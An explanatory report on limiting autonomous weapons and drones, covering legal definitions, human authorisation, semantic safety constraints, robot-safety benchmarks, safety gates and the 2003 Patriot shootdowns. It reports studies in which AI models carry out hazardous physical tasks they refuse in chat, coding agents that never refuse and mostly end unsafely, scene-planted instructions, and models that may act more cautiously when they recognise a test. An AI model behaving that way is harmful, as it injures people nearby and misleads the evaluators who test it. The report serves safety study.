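# Restraining armed AI systems: semantic safety constraints, hardware interlocks and human authorisation in autonomous weapons and drones

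## What are autonomous weapons, and what does embodied AI add to them?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have argued about such weapons for more than a decade, and cheap drones have made the issue more practical. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Most of them depend on a radio link to a person who flies the aircraft, finds the target and orders the strike. Jamming, hills or distance can cut that link, and a drone without it usually falls or drifts off course. Software that can finish the attack without the link removes this weakness. It also reduces the number of people needed, since one small strike drone currently requires a crew of three to six.

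Cost also drives demand for cheap guns and interceptors that aim themselves. An Iranian Shahed drone costs around $35,000, while some of the American missiles that shoot it down cost around $4 million, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026).

As software carries out more of an attack, more of the limits on that attack must be in the machine itself. An operator watching a screen can notice an ambulance and hold fire, but a weapon out of radio contact is restrained only by what its makers and commander put into it before launch. Embodied AI, meaning an AI model that perceives the physical world and directs a machine that acts in it, would let them include orders in ordinary language.

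A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the strike. Suppose a commander sends one to attack military vehicles inside a square five kilometres on a side, for 30 minutes. It has a radio link to an operator, but the link may fail at any point. A position fix and a clock reading show whether the munition is still within its area and time limits, provided the instruments work. No instrument on board can measure whether something is a military vehicle, so software has to judge that by interpreting an image.

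### From sensor to shot

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive governing these weapons in the American forces, lists jobs that software may take over: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot and homing in. For the loitering munition, the whole chain runs roughly as follows.

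1. A camera supplies pictures of the ground.
2. Detection software marks the parts of each picture that may hold an object of interest, and follows them from frame to frame.
3. Identification attaches a class to each object: tank, lorry, tractor, ambulance.
4. Selection singles out one of those objects as the target.
5. Authorisation permits the engagement, which means the use of force against that one target. The permission may come from a person at that moment or from a rule that someone loaded before take-off.
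6. Arming makes the warhead live. Until then a safe-and-arm device keeps the explosive train interrupted.
7. Firing, for this munition, is the final dive and the explosion.

In practice, the steps do not always happen in the order listed. A safe-and-arm device responds to the physical conditions of launch without using camera data, so the warhead may be live well before the software has selected anything. Errors at one step can also affect later ones. If the software labels an ambulance as an army lorry at the third step, the ambulance becomes a candidate target at the fourth, and anyone who has to approve the attack at the fifth sees it labelled as an army lorry.

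### Two definitions and where they part

The American directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator chose the individual target or a "specific target group", even if software then does all the tracking, timing and homing. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. The loitering munition is therefore autonomous whenever it is allowed to strike without an operator's approval, because its commander chose only a class of object and an area on the map.

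States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on particular kinds of conventional arms, and since 2017 in a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines them slightly differently, as weapons combined with other technology that can together "identify, select, and engage a target" while no operator intervenes "in the execution of these tasks". A system still counts if an operator sets the parameters of the target. The loitering munition meets this definition, as it does the American one.

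The two texts may classify borderline weapons differently. The American directive classes a missile that locks on to its target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the only objects in the seeker's view when it switches on are the ones an operator chose. The Geneva draft has no semi-autonomous class. The missile finds and hits something without anyone intervening while it does so, but it is open to argument whether the crew's earlier choice counts as intervention "in the execution of these tasks". The draft also allows for the later exclusion of certain types of system, which could include this missile.

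The Geneva draft also lists identification as a separate task, joined to the others by "and", whereas the Pentagon's glossary treats it as part of selection. A government could therefore argue that a weapon falls outside the draft if a person identified the objects, even though software then chose among them. The draft neither endorses that reading nor rules it out.

Another question is what counts as the "weapon". CSIS objects that people still interpret the American category in terms of the drone or the missile, when the software that assigns targets to many drones at once may be doing the selecting. It would extend the definition to any such software. The Geneva phrase, which refers to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, is already easier to apply to a system whose parts are in different places. Others want less change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons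 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for an update.

Neither wording is quite settled. The Geneva group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Turkey said in another United Nations transcript that it considers the report's characterisation descriptive and open to later revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires the Pentagon to update its directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

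### What a person has to do

For a unit in the field, the definitions matter less than what a person must do, or refrain from doing, for the weapon to fire. The usual terms, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) compares with the American categories, are human in, on or out of the loop.

With a human in the loop, an operator must approve each engagement. The munition finds a vehicle, sends the operator a picture and waits. If the radio fails, no approval can arrive, so the munition should not strike.

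With a human on the loop, the munition strikes unless somebody stops it. The American directive requires that operators of such a weapon be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so supervision depends on having enough time. A supervisor with two seconds and a blurred image has little practical ability to stop the strike. Supervision also depends on the radio. An operator who is content with the attack sends no signal, and a broken radio sends none either. Unless the designers have made the munition check its link, it cannot distinguish a lost connection from the supervisor's consent.

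With a human out of the loop, the munition acts alone after launch, so the last human decision is the commander's choice of a square area, a half-hour window and a type of target.

The primer contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, but the directive classes a weapon that needs no further input to attack as autonomous, even if an operator "on the loop" can override it. American policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human to approve every shot, though many readers take it that way. In a separate note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

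Scholars who want a person to be able to intervene disagree about how much control that requires. JURIST's July 2026 legal commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* cites a survey of the debate by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University, in which the demands range from an ability to cancel or suspend an attack to direct control "at all times". A loitering munition with an unreliable radio could meet the first demand while the radio was working, but it could never meet the demand for constant control.

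A weapon can also change modes in flight. Engineers can describe this by its permission state, the set of actions the software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. While the link holds, the munition's permission state might cover only searching and tracking. When the link drops, the commander's settings could narrow that to flying home, or widen it to striking whatever the software has identified as a military vehicle. These settings make it a very different weapon, but someone looking at it on the launcher could not tell which had been chosen.

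### What embodied AI would change

The AI in most fielded drones is narrow. An image recogniser takes a picture and returns a location, a label from a fixed list and a score for how well the picture fits the label. It can pick out vehicles and steer a drone through the last stretch to a target when the pilot has lost the signal, but it cannot receive an order. If the commander wants the munition to spare vehicles that carry wounded, somebody must define those vehicles as a class of object, gather pictures of them and retrain the recogniser. According to CSIS, such target recognition and help with navigation are routine in Ukraine. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which draws on interviews and Steckler's own time as an Army aviation officer, found that AI in the American forces also consists mostly of narrow applications and that drone autonomy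 "still requires significant pilot involvement".

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, and outputs commands that move a machine's arms, grippers or other parts. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that pairs such a model with a reasoning model that directs it. In the paper's example, a user asks the system to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The reasoning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, makes a plan and gives the action model one instruction at a time, such as to pack the rain jacket. The action model splits each instruction into segments a few seconds long, and can write out still smaller motions in words, such as moving the gripper to the left, before carrying them out. The reasoning model checks that each step has succeeded before moving on to the next.

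Two results in that work are relevant to weapons, although its robots were civilian. A single model controlled three different robots, including a humanoid, without extra training for each, and a robot could do tasks for which the training data came only from another robot. Testers can check a recogniser with a fixed list of classes on every class, but they cannot check a robot that takes open-ended instructions on every task it might be given. The team's benchmark had 230 tasks, a sample of what people might ask for.

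If the loitering munition carried a pair of models like that, the commander could write the order as "attack military vehicles, but leave alone any that carry wounded". Nobody would have to prepare a class called "vehicle with wounded". The second half of that order is a semantic safety constraint, a limit that depends on what a scene or an order means, and therefore on the model's interpretation of it. This accounts for most of what embodied AI adds, both good and bad. The munition could respect distinctions that no fixed list contains, but only as well as the model interprets the picture and the words. The Gemini team built a limit of this sort into its robots, as one layer of protection, by having the models reason explicitly about safety violations.

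Narrow recognition is already used in weapons. Vision-language-action models, and the reasoning models that direct them, are publicly documented in civil robots and laboratory trials, but neither the CSIS paper nor the press accounts of the newest American gun mention one aboard a weapon. Armed forces publish little about what they test, so this doesn't rule out secret programmes. For now, though, arguments about how such a model would behave in a munition are extrapolated from robots that do tasks such as packing suitcases.

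### Systems of 2025 and 2026

The Bullfrog, made by Allen Control Systems, is a 300-pound robotic mount for an ordinary machine gun. The US Army and Navy already use it, and the US Marine Corps chose it in July 2026 for a vehicle-borne defence against drones. The maker says a kill can cost as little as $10. TechSpot reports that the software detects, identifies and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator, who must give the command to fire. The first prototype contract is worth $6.2 million, according to the same report.

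Military Times calls the Bullfrog an autonomous weapon system, and the JURIST commentary cites it as fielded hardware that meets the American definition. If the maker's account is right, the gun is semi-autonomous in this mode, because an operator decides on each target. TechSpot has a more serious concern, that the person's part has shrunk to a single decision, perhaps made under pressure and based largely on what the software displays. TechSpot also noticed company footage in which the gun turns from objects in the air to targets on the ground, with no visible software protection against treating people as targets. Promotional video is weak evidence of how a Marine unit will configure the weapon. But it does show that the turret can point at the ground, so something other than the range of movement shown there must confine the gun to drones if it is to be used only against them.

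Russia's V2U drone is much closer to the other end. CSIS describes it as fully autonomous, but the same paper says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest. The two statements are consistent only if "autonomy" means something different in each. CSIS reserves true autonomy for a machine that takes a goal and then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds its target and chooses how to strike. The American directive requires far less. A crude drone that selects one vehicle out of several and hits it without human approval is an autonomous weapon system under the directive, however poorly it performs the other tasks.

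Merops is an AI-powered defensive system that targets other drones. Its AS3 interceptor appeared at a NATO live-fire demonstration in Nowa Deba, Poland, in November 2025. A wrong identification usually does less harm when the target is unmanned, which helps to explain why so much of the early automation is in air defence.

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the forces, but the department needs legislation from Congress to establish it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for its initial operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

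### Where a limit can sit

A commander's limits on the loitering munition can be implemented in three places. The first is the AI model, which can be trained or instructed not to attack an ambulance, for example. The second is the rest of the software, on the munition or in the command system. A few lines of ordinary code can check that the munition is inside the square and within the half hour, and a runtime monitor, a small and separately checked program, can override the main controller when it is about to break a limit. The third is a physical device called a hardware interlock, which prevents an action such as arming the warhead until certain conditions hold, even if the main software commands it.

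Human authorisation means that a person must approve an engagement before it can proceed. The operator supplies the approval, but something on the munition has to prevent a strike without it. That mechanism may be an instruction to the AI model, a line of code or a break in a firing circuit, so human authorisation is not quite a fourth place for a restraint. The operator's refusal is only as strong as the mechanism the designer chose.

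## What are semantic safety constraints, and how reliably do AI models keep them?

An order to attack military vehicles except those carrying wounded people sets a limit that no instrument on a munition can check. Researchers have begun to measure the same problem in civil robots, where the stakes are lower.

Robot safety used to mean keeping physical quantities within set limits. A robot working beside people had to limit its force, power and speed and keep a minimum distance from them, and its planner had to find a collision-free path. Sensors can measure all of these, and a controller can stop the arm when one goes out of range. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEASH* that such limits miss some hazards. For example, an arm can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water. The harm comes from what the two objects are, not from how the arm moves.

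In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints too numerous to list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or giving peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. They recall that roboticists in 2009 explained that they had not built Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into their machines because the laws "are in English". Models that process images and language have removed that obstacle. A robot can now receive a rule in English, and experiments can measure how often it follows the rule.

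### Three ways to give a model a limit

Developers can train a model to follow safety constraints more reliably. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) made 200 training examples that each paired a picture with a physical constraint on a robot. The worked answer in each example listed every object in the picture, marked it as allowed or forbidden, and pointed only at the allowed ones. The team trained a Gemini robotics model to imitate these answers, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty each time it pointed at a forbidden object. The trained model broke constraints less often than any of the major models in the comparison. The constraint was still given in the prompt, and the model had learned to check objects against it.

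The second way is to write the rules down in a robot constitution, a list of plain-language rules that the developer puts before every request to the model. People can read, debate and edit these rules, which they can't do with a model's parameters. Sermanet and colleagues used software to write most of their rules. They gave a model an ordinary photograph of a home or office, and it proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change, and the model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, with rules to forbid the bad ones. A further process searched for situations in which a rule gave the wrong answer and amended the rule. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot from injuring a human being, so a robot following it might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law told the robot to minimise harm.

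Rules written this way can be odd. One forbade the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which the team thought might suit some places but severely limit a robot in others.

The third way is to give the model an instruction at run time that is specific to the machine or the job, such as that this arm cannot lift more than 20 kilograms or that tonight's targets are vehicles of a certain kind. PurSec Lab's *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark* gives an idea of how much such instructions matter. It tested robot planners on 6,069 instructions on which they should have abstained, and the best model did so on only 39.0 per cent. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a reasoning model made for robots, abstained on 16.5 per cent. Changes to the prompt, such as adding cautionary instructions or worked examples, raised the abstention rate to as much as 93.6 per cent. This is encouraging, but it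 also means that the same model's behaviour depended heavily on text that somebody had to remember to include.

A loitering munition could have all three kinds of limit: training not to attack ambulances, a standing list of rules, and the commander's order for the day. One misreading of the picture can defeat all three, so they would not be independent protections.

### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind has published a series of semantic safety tests named after Asimov. In the first, from March 2025, the model receives a scene as a picture or a description, some context, and an instruction. It must judge whether the instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates that constitution. Some of the scenes come from hospital injury reports. The model's score, called the alignment rate, is the share of its judgements that match those of human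 raters, and guessing scores about 50 per cent. The whole collection has almost three million instructions, but only 2,273 are set aside for scoring.

The best alignment rate was 84.3 per cent, which Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved with a constitution of 128 rules. That figure is the average of two conditions. In the normal condition, the model's answers matched the raters' 87.7 per cent of the time. The rate was 80.9 per cent when the testers reversed what the model treated as good and bad, which they did to measure the effect of the constitution alone.

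Without a constitution, the same model scored 83.6 per cent in the normal condition and 33.6 per cent in the reversed one. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the model then had to answer a vaguer question. The rules added about four points when the model was already inclined to behave well and 47 when it wasn't. Some very short constitutions did slightly better than the winner in the normal condition but fell to around 61 per cent in the reversed one, because a rule that amounts to "act as a good person would" relies on the model's idea of a good person. Specific rules held up better, but the winning constitution was so detailed that it ran to about 300,000 characters, which is too long for most people to review and slow for a model to process before each decision.

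Models find it easier to judge an instruction than to work out what a particular machine may do in a particular place. Jindal and colleagues ran the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark on the leading models of September 2025. It has three parts: 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos, and 164 pictures that each come with a constraint on the robot's body. On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the most likely injury in 92.3 per cent of cases on average. They were worse at judging how a proposed action would change the risk, with a top score of 74 per cent.

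Video was harder still. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy in recognising risks was 27 points lower than in text and GPT-5's was 40 points lower, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell much less. The models also had to identify the last moment at which somebody could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of the videos, but half a second may be all the time left to stop a munition in its final dive.

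The third part gave the worst results. A model might be told that its robot could not lift more than a certain weight or touch anything hot, and then have to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. It failed if it pointed to even one forbidden object. Failure rates ran from 38.6 to 75 per cent. A weapon's constraints would differ from those of a robot gripper, but the model would still have to read the limit, look at the scene and decide which objects the limit covers.

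The latest test in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, arrived with the Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. It examines how the reasoning model supervises the action model beneath it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as measuring whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. A weapon designed to stop and ask a human would need similar abilities. The launch announcements give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refer readers to a separate safety report.

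Google did chart two other safety results. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report large gains in following safety instructions and in noticing people nearby. They also say that the model halted a humanoid robot when a person came close and resumed work once the area was clear. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for a company that sells customer-service software, gives the values from the chart. ER 2 scored 97.9 per cent for following safety instructions, compared with 47.2 per cent for ER 1.6, and 93.0 per cent for detecting people within a metre, compared with 51.1 per cent. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. If they are right, and if the test resembles the pictures-and-constraints part of ASIMOV-2.0, the best models went from breaking about four constraints in ten to about one in fifty in under a year. The announcements do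 not say how similar the two tests are.

### When the model has to act

AI models can refuse a hazardous request in text but carry it out when they control a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models the same five hazardous requests, first as text and then with control of a two-armed robot. One request was to put a can on a burner, and the can held compressed air. Another was to stab whichever object was not the bread, and the other object was a baby doll. The models refused 73 per cent of the time in text, but only 18 to 25 per cent of the time when controlling a simulated robot, depending on how they gave it commands.

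Failure to recognise the objects explains only part of the drop. Models often misidentified them, and this was the most common failure that the team found in its records of the physical trials. But when models answered in text as the robot's controller, with a list of the objects, they refused the compressed-air request in 51 of 70 samples. Given the same list and actual control of the simulated gripper, they never refused it. In the 174 physical runs in which a model went ahead with this task, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, which the same models readily bring up in conversation.

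Results on the physical robot were similar. Six models refused 18 per cent of 612 trials when they commanded the gripper's position, and three of them refused 41 per cent of 252 trials when they commanded the joints. Models seem to consider harm mainly at the start of a trial. Only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had begun to move, and in 11 of those the clue had been legible in the first image.

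The study is small, with five tasks and one wording for each, and the models did not miss every hazard. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which reuses four of the tasks, found that four of its six models refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll in most trials. That is the only task where the harm is obvious from the scene. The models did not refuse requests where they had to infer the hazard from what an object contains, and they would have to infer "carries wounded" in the same way.

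In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested three models on 36 tasks as coding agents that write and run their own programs to control a robot arm. No model refused a task or stopped to ask for confirmation. Between 72 and 94 per cent of episodes ended unsafely, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did first. Some tasks involved a malicious user or outside manipulation, but harmless-sounding requests from users who had not noticed a danger ended unsafely just as often, in 71 to 100 per cent of cases. Five tasks were run once each on a physical arm, and all ended unsafely.

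In this test, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, reached an unsafe outcome in 72 per cent of episodes at its lowest reasoning setting and 94 per cent at its highest. But Jindal and colleagues had found that extra reasoning reduced violations in ASIMOV-2.0. The two results are compatible, because the ASIMOV-2.0 prompts included the constraint, so a model that reasoned longer could check against it. Where nobody has mentioned a danger, longer reasoning may mostly make the model better at finishing the job.

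### What added safety gates achieve

GPT-6 Astra did far better in the study by Zhu and colleagues, where it caused harm in 11 per cent of simulated runs before the team added any protection. That study used different tasks and different software around the model. A harm rate therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks, and it cannot be assumed to hold in a new setting.

Zhu and colleagues built 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical arm, covering five kinds of hazard. Some orders were harmful in themselves. Others were innocent, but the obvious way to do them was careless, such as carrying a full cup over a laptop. In some runs a danger appeared midway, such as a cat jumping into the basket where the robot was about to put a dumbbell. The remaining tasks tested whether the robot would follow instructions planted in the scene, and whether it remembered an earlier warning, such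 as a pear allergy. The team counted near misses as harm, including a knife passing over a hand.

They then added three gates, run by a separate, faster model that used current camera images. The first gate reviewed the order before planning began, the second reviewed each proposed movement, and the third reviewed certain irreversible steps just before the robot took them. Each approval covered only the task or step under review, so in this report's terms, the robot had a very narrow permission state that the gates kept renewing.

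| Model | Harm in simulation, no gates | Harm in simulation, with gates | Harmful physical runs out of 13, no gates | Harmful physical runs out of 13, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0.00% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | not run | not run |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not run | not run | 3 | 0 |
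| Grok 4.7 | not run | not run | 10 | 5 |

The gates reduced harm for every model and added under 2 per cent to the running time of the two models on which the team measured it. The robots also safely completed more tasks, so the gates did not reduce harm just by making them refuse everything. By contrast, a commercial robot-control service in the same study caused no harm but safely completed only 28 per cent of its tasks.

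Four models had no harmful runs on the physical arm with the gates on, but 13 runs is a very small sample. A model with a true harm rate of 20 per cent would still complete 13 independent runs without harm about one time in eighteen. The 276 simulated runs behind GPT-6 Astra's zero harm rate are better evidence, although they are 92 tasks each run three times.

Without gates, all three models that ran in both settings caused harm more often on the physical arm than in simulation. With so few physical runs, and a different arm and mix of tasks, that could easily be chance. The difference in how models handled tasks involving people is harder to dismiss. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation, but with a real person at the table, neither they nor the other two leading models ever managed to move a cleaver around a hand or pass someone a small knife. Zhu and colleagues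 call this the Human-Presence Gap. In this case the simulation made the models look bolder than they were, which is the safer direction for an error, but a developer who tuned a machine only in simulation would not have known about the gap.

The gates use a different model from the planner, but they judge the same images and follow the same written policy. For weapons, this weakness matters more than the small numbers do. Zhu and colleagues also found that some unsafe proposals got past the gates when the planner was poor, which explains the remaining harm for GPT-6 Luna.

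### What a violation rate means over 1,000 decisions

Suppose munitions running the same model examine 1,000 vehicles over several weeks, and 50 of them are ambulances or carry wounded. The constraint matters only for those 50. If the model breaks it 2.1 per cent of the time, as a score of 97.9 per cent implies, it will wrongly clear about one protected vehicle for attack on average, and the chance of at least one such error is about 65 per cent. At 5.8 per cent, the figure for Gemini 4 Argon with gates, the average rises to about three, and at 38.6 per cent to about 19. If all 1,000 vehicles were protected, these rates would give 21, 58 and 386 errors.

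If the model mistakes 5 per cent of the other 950 vehicles for protected ones, it will call off about 48 legitimate attacks. A commander is likely to notice these aborted attacks well before one wrong strike, and would naturally ask for a less cautious setting. Gates like those of Zhu and colleagues have such a setting because they work with a threshold.

This arithmetic treats errors as independent, but the robot experiments suggest they are not. In the physical trials by Sun, Leet and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll. A model with an average violation rate of 2 per cent could be right about nearly everything but misidentify one country's field ambulances every time. Every munition running that model would then make the same mistake, so violations would cluster where and when those ambulances were operating.

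Low violation rates also take many trials to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident that a model breaks a constraint less than once in 1,000 relevant decisions, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, more than ten times the number of simulated runs behind any one result in the table.

### Do these results carry over to weapons?

They carry over as a warning about a type of failure, and much less well as numbers.

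A weapon's model may be narrower than the models in these robots, and better tested. It may need to distinguish only a few dozen kinds of object, and the maker can collect thousands of pictures of each. Jindal and colleagues succeeded with 200 examples, which suggests that training a model for one well-defined job needs few examples. A specialist recogniser could well be more reliable about ambulances than a general model is about pressurised cans. But narrow training helps only with distinctions that somebody thought of in advance, and the reason for wanting embodied AI was that it could follow open-ended orders.

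A drone that has lost its radio link must rely on a model small enough to run on board. In ASIMOV-2.0, small models were generally worse than large ones at judging risk. GPT-5 Mini scored 20 points lower than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. Google DeepMind (2026) says its own on-device robot model has a limited ability to generalise to unfamiliar tasks.

In most of these tests the user was cooperative or merely careless, and nobody tried to make one object look like another. An enemy has every reason to mislead a weapon's model, so laboratory failure rates probably understate those in combat. Sun, Leet and colleagues add that models may behave more cautiously when they recognise a test, which would also make the measured failure rates too low.

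A civil model that refuses to stab a doll can draw on a general reluctance to do harm, which its developers trained into it. In the physical trials, about half of the refusals that came before any movement were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. Similar caution would be desirable in a weapon, since the law of armed conflict requires precautions in attack. But a weapon will not work unless its developers remove or override the general reluctance, and its restraint then depends more heavily on written rules. The nearest public experiment is the reversed condition in the first ASIMOV test, which inverted the model's values. Even with the best constitution, the model still disagreed with people on about one judgement in five. The parallel is rough, because a military model would not have its values inverted, but it shows that the written rules would come under strain.

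Google does not offer its models for such work. The technical summary *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tells users to keep the model out of safety-critical settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic safeguards as one of several layers, including physical ones, and warns that the earlier 1.5 models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

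None of these studies tested a military model, and armed forces publish little about their own tests. To judge whether a particular weapon keeps a semantic constraint, an outsider would need its error rate for each kind of protected person and object, measured through the weapon's own sensor at the ranges, speeds and light levels at which it will operate. They would also need the number of trials and the rate of mistaken refusals, since a model can achieve a low error rate by refusing too much. The tests would need to be repeated against people trying to fool the weapon, and again after every change to the model or its instructions.

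## How can an armed machine come to act outside its limits?

A weapon can attack something its commander meant to spare because its model misreads a scene. Even if the model is sound, someone may load the wrong setting or an enemy may feed the sensors false data. In each case, the machine does something that the people responsible for it had ruled out. A weapon that carries out an unlawful order is a different problem, since none of its limits has failed.

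The causes fall into six kinds, which enter the chain from sensor to shot at different steps.

| Cause | Step where the error enters | Limit that fails | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Detection or identification | Any limit that depends on what the object is, including a person's approval if it relies on the same label | Fatal accidents with weapons |
| Conditions that nobody tested | Usually identification or selection | Rules and thresholds that suited other conditions | Fatal accidents with weapons |
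| Deception of the sensors by an enemy | Sensing | Limits on the kind of target, and limits of place if the position data are false | Research on civil robots and vehicles |
| Misleading or misread instructions | Selection | Semantic safety constraints | Tests on civil robots |
| Changed software or mission settings | Authorisation | The permission state | An accident with an unarmed military boat |
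| A model that departs from its instructions by itself | Any step the model controls | All the limits that the model itself is supposed to keep | Tests of civil software agents |

Real accidents tend to have several causes. The best documented ones combined misperception with conditions for which the system was poorly prepared.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and soldiers in a control station see the results as icons on a screen (MIT Technology Review). In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. But its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

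At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, using criteria broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's descent met those criteria, so a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.

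The crew's second check was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a military aircraft's transponder answers a coded radio challenge. The battery sent its challenge in the encrypted mode and got no answer because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

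The battery was also short of information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The ministry says the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the inquiry found that if the crew had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

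US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The rules allowed the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile, and the software had labelled the Tornado as one. People authorised the engagement, but they relied on that wrong label and the lack of a transponder signal.

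The second shootdown happened on 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also classified the jet as a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that each report made the operators at all three places more confident that the jet was a missile. Two interceptors killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

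The three reports all concerned the same aircraft, and the batteries used the same type of equipment, so the reports were less independent than they looked. This was probably a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats two safeguards that were assumed to fail independently. Central Command's public summary did not explain why the operators were fooled, so the exact fault remains unknown. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command's investigators also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for putting the battery into launch status, so a limit failed at authorisation as well as at identification.

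### Why a rare error did so much damage

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, and US Patriot units mistakenly shot down two of the aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005 per cent per sortie. But those units carried out only 11 engagements in all, nine of them against ballistic missiles, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. Any weapon that operates where protected objects vastly outnumber real targets will have this problem, and an accuracy figure per object will hide it.

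The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

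Hawley found that operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix this in later upgrades, and operator training did not cover it. The developers assumed that crews would compensate but never tested whether they could, even though safety depended on the software and crew working together. The larger failure, however, was not acting on the existing test results.

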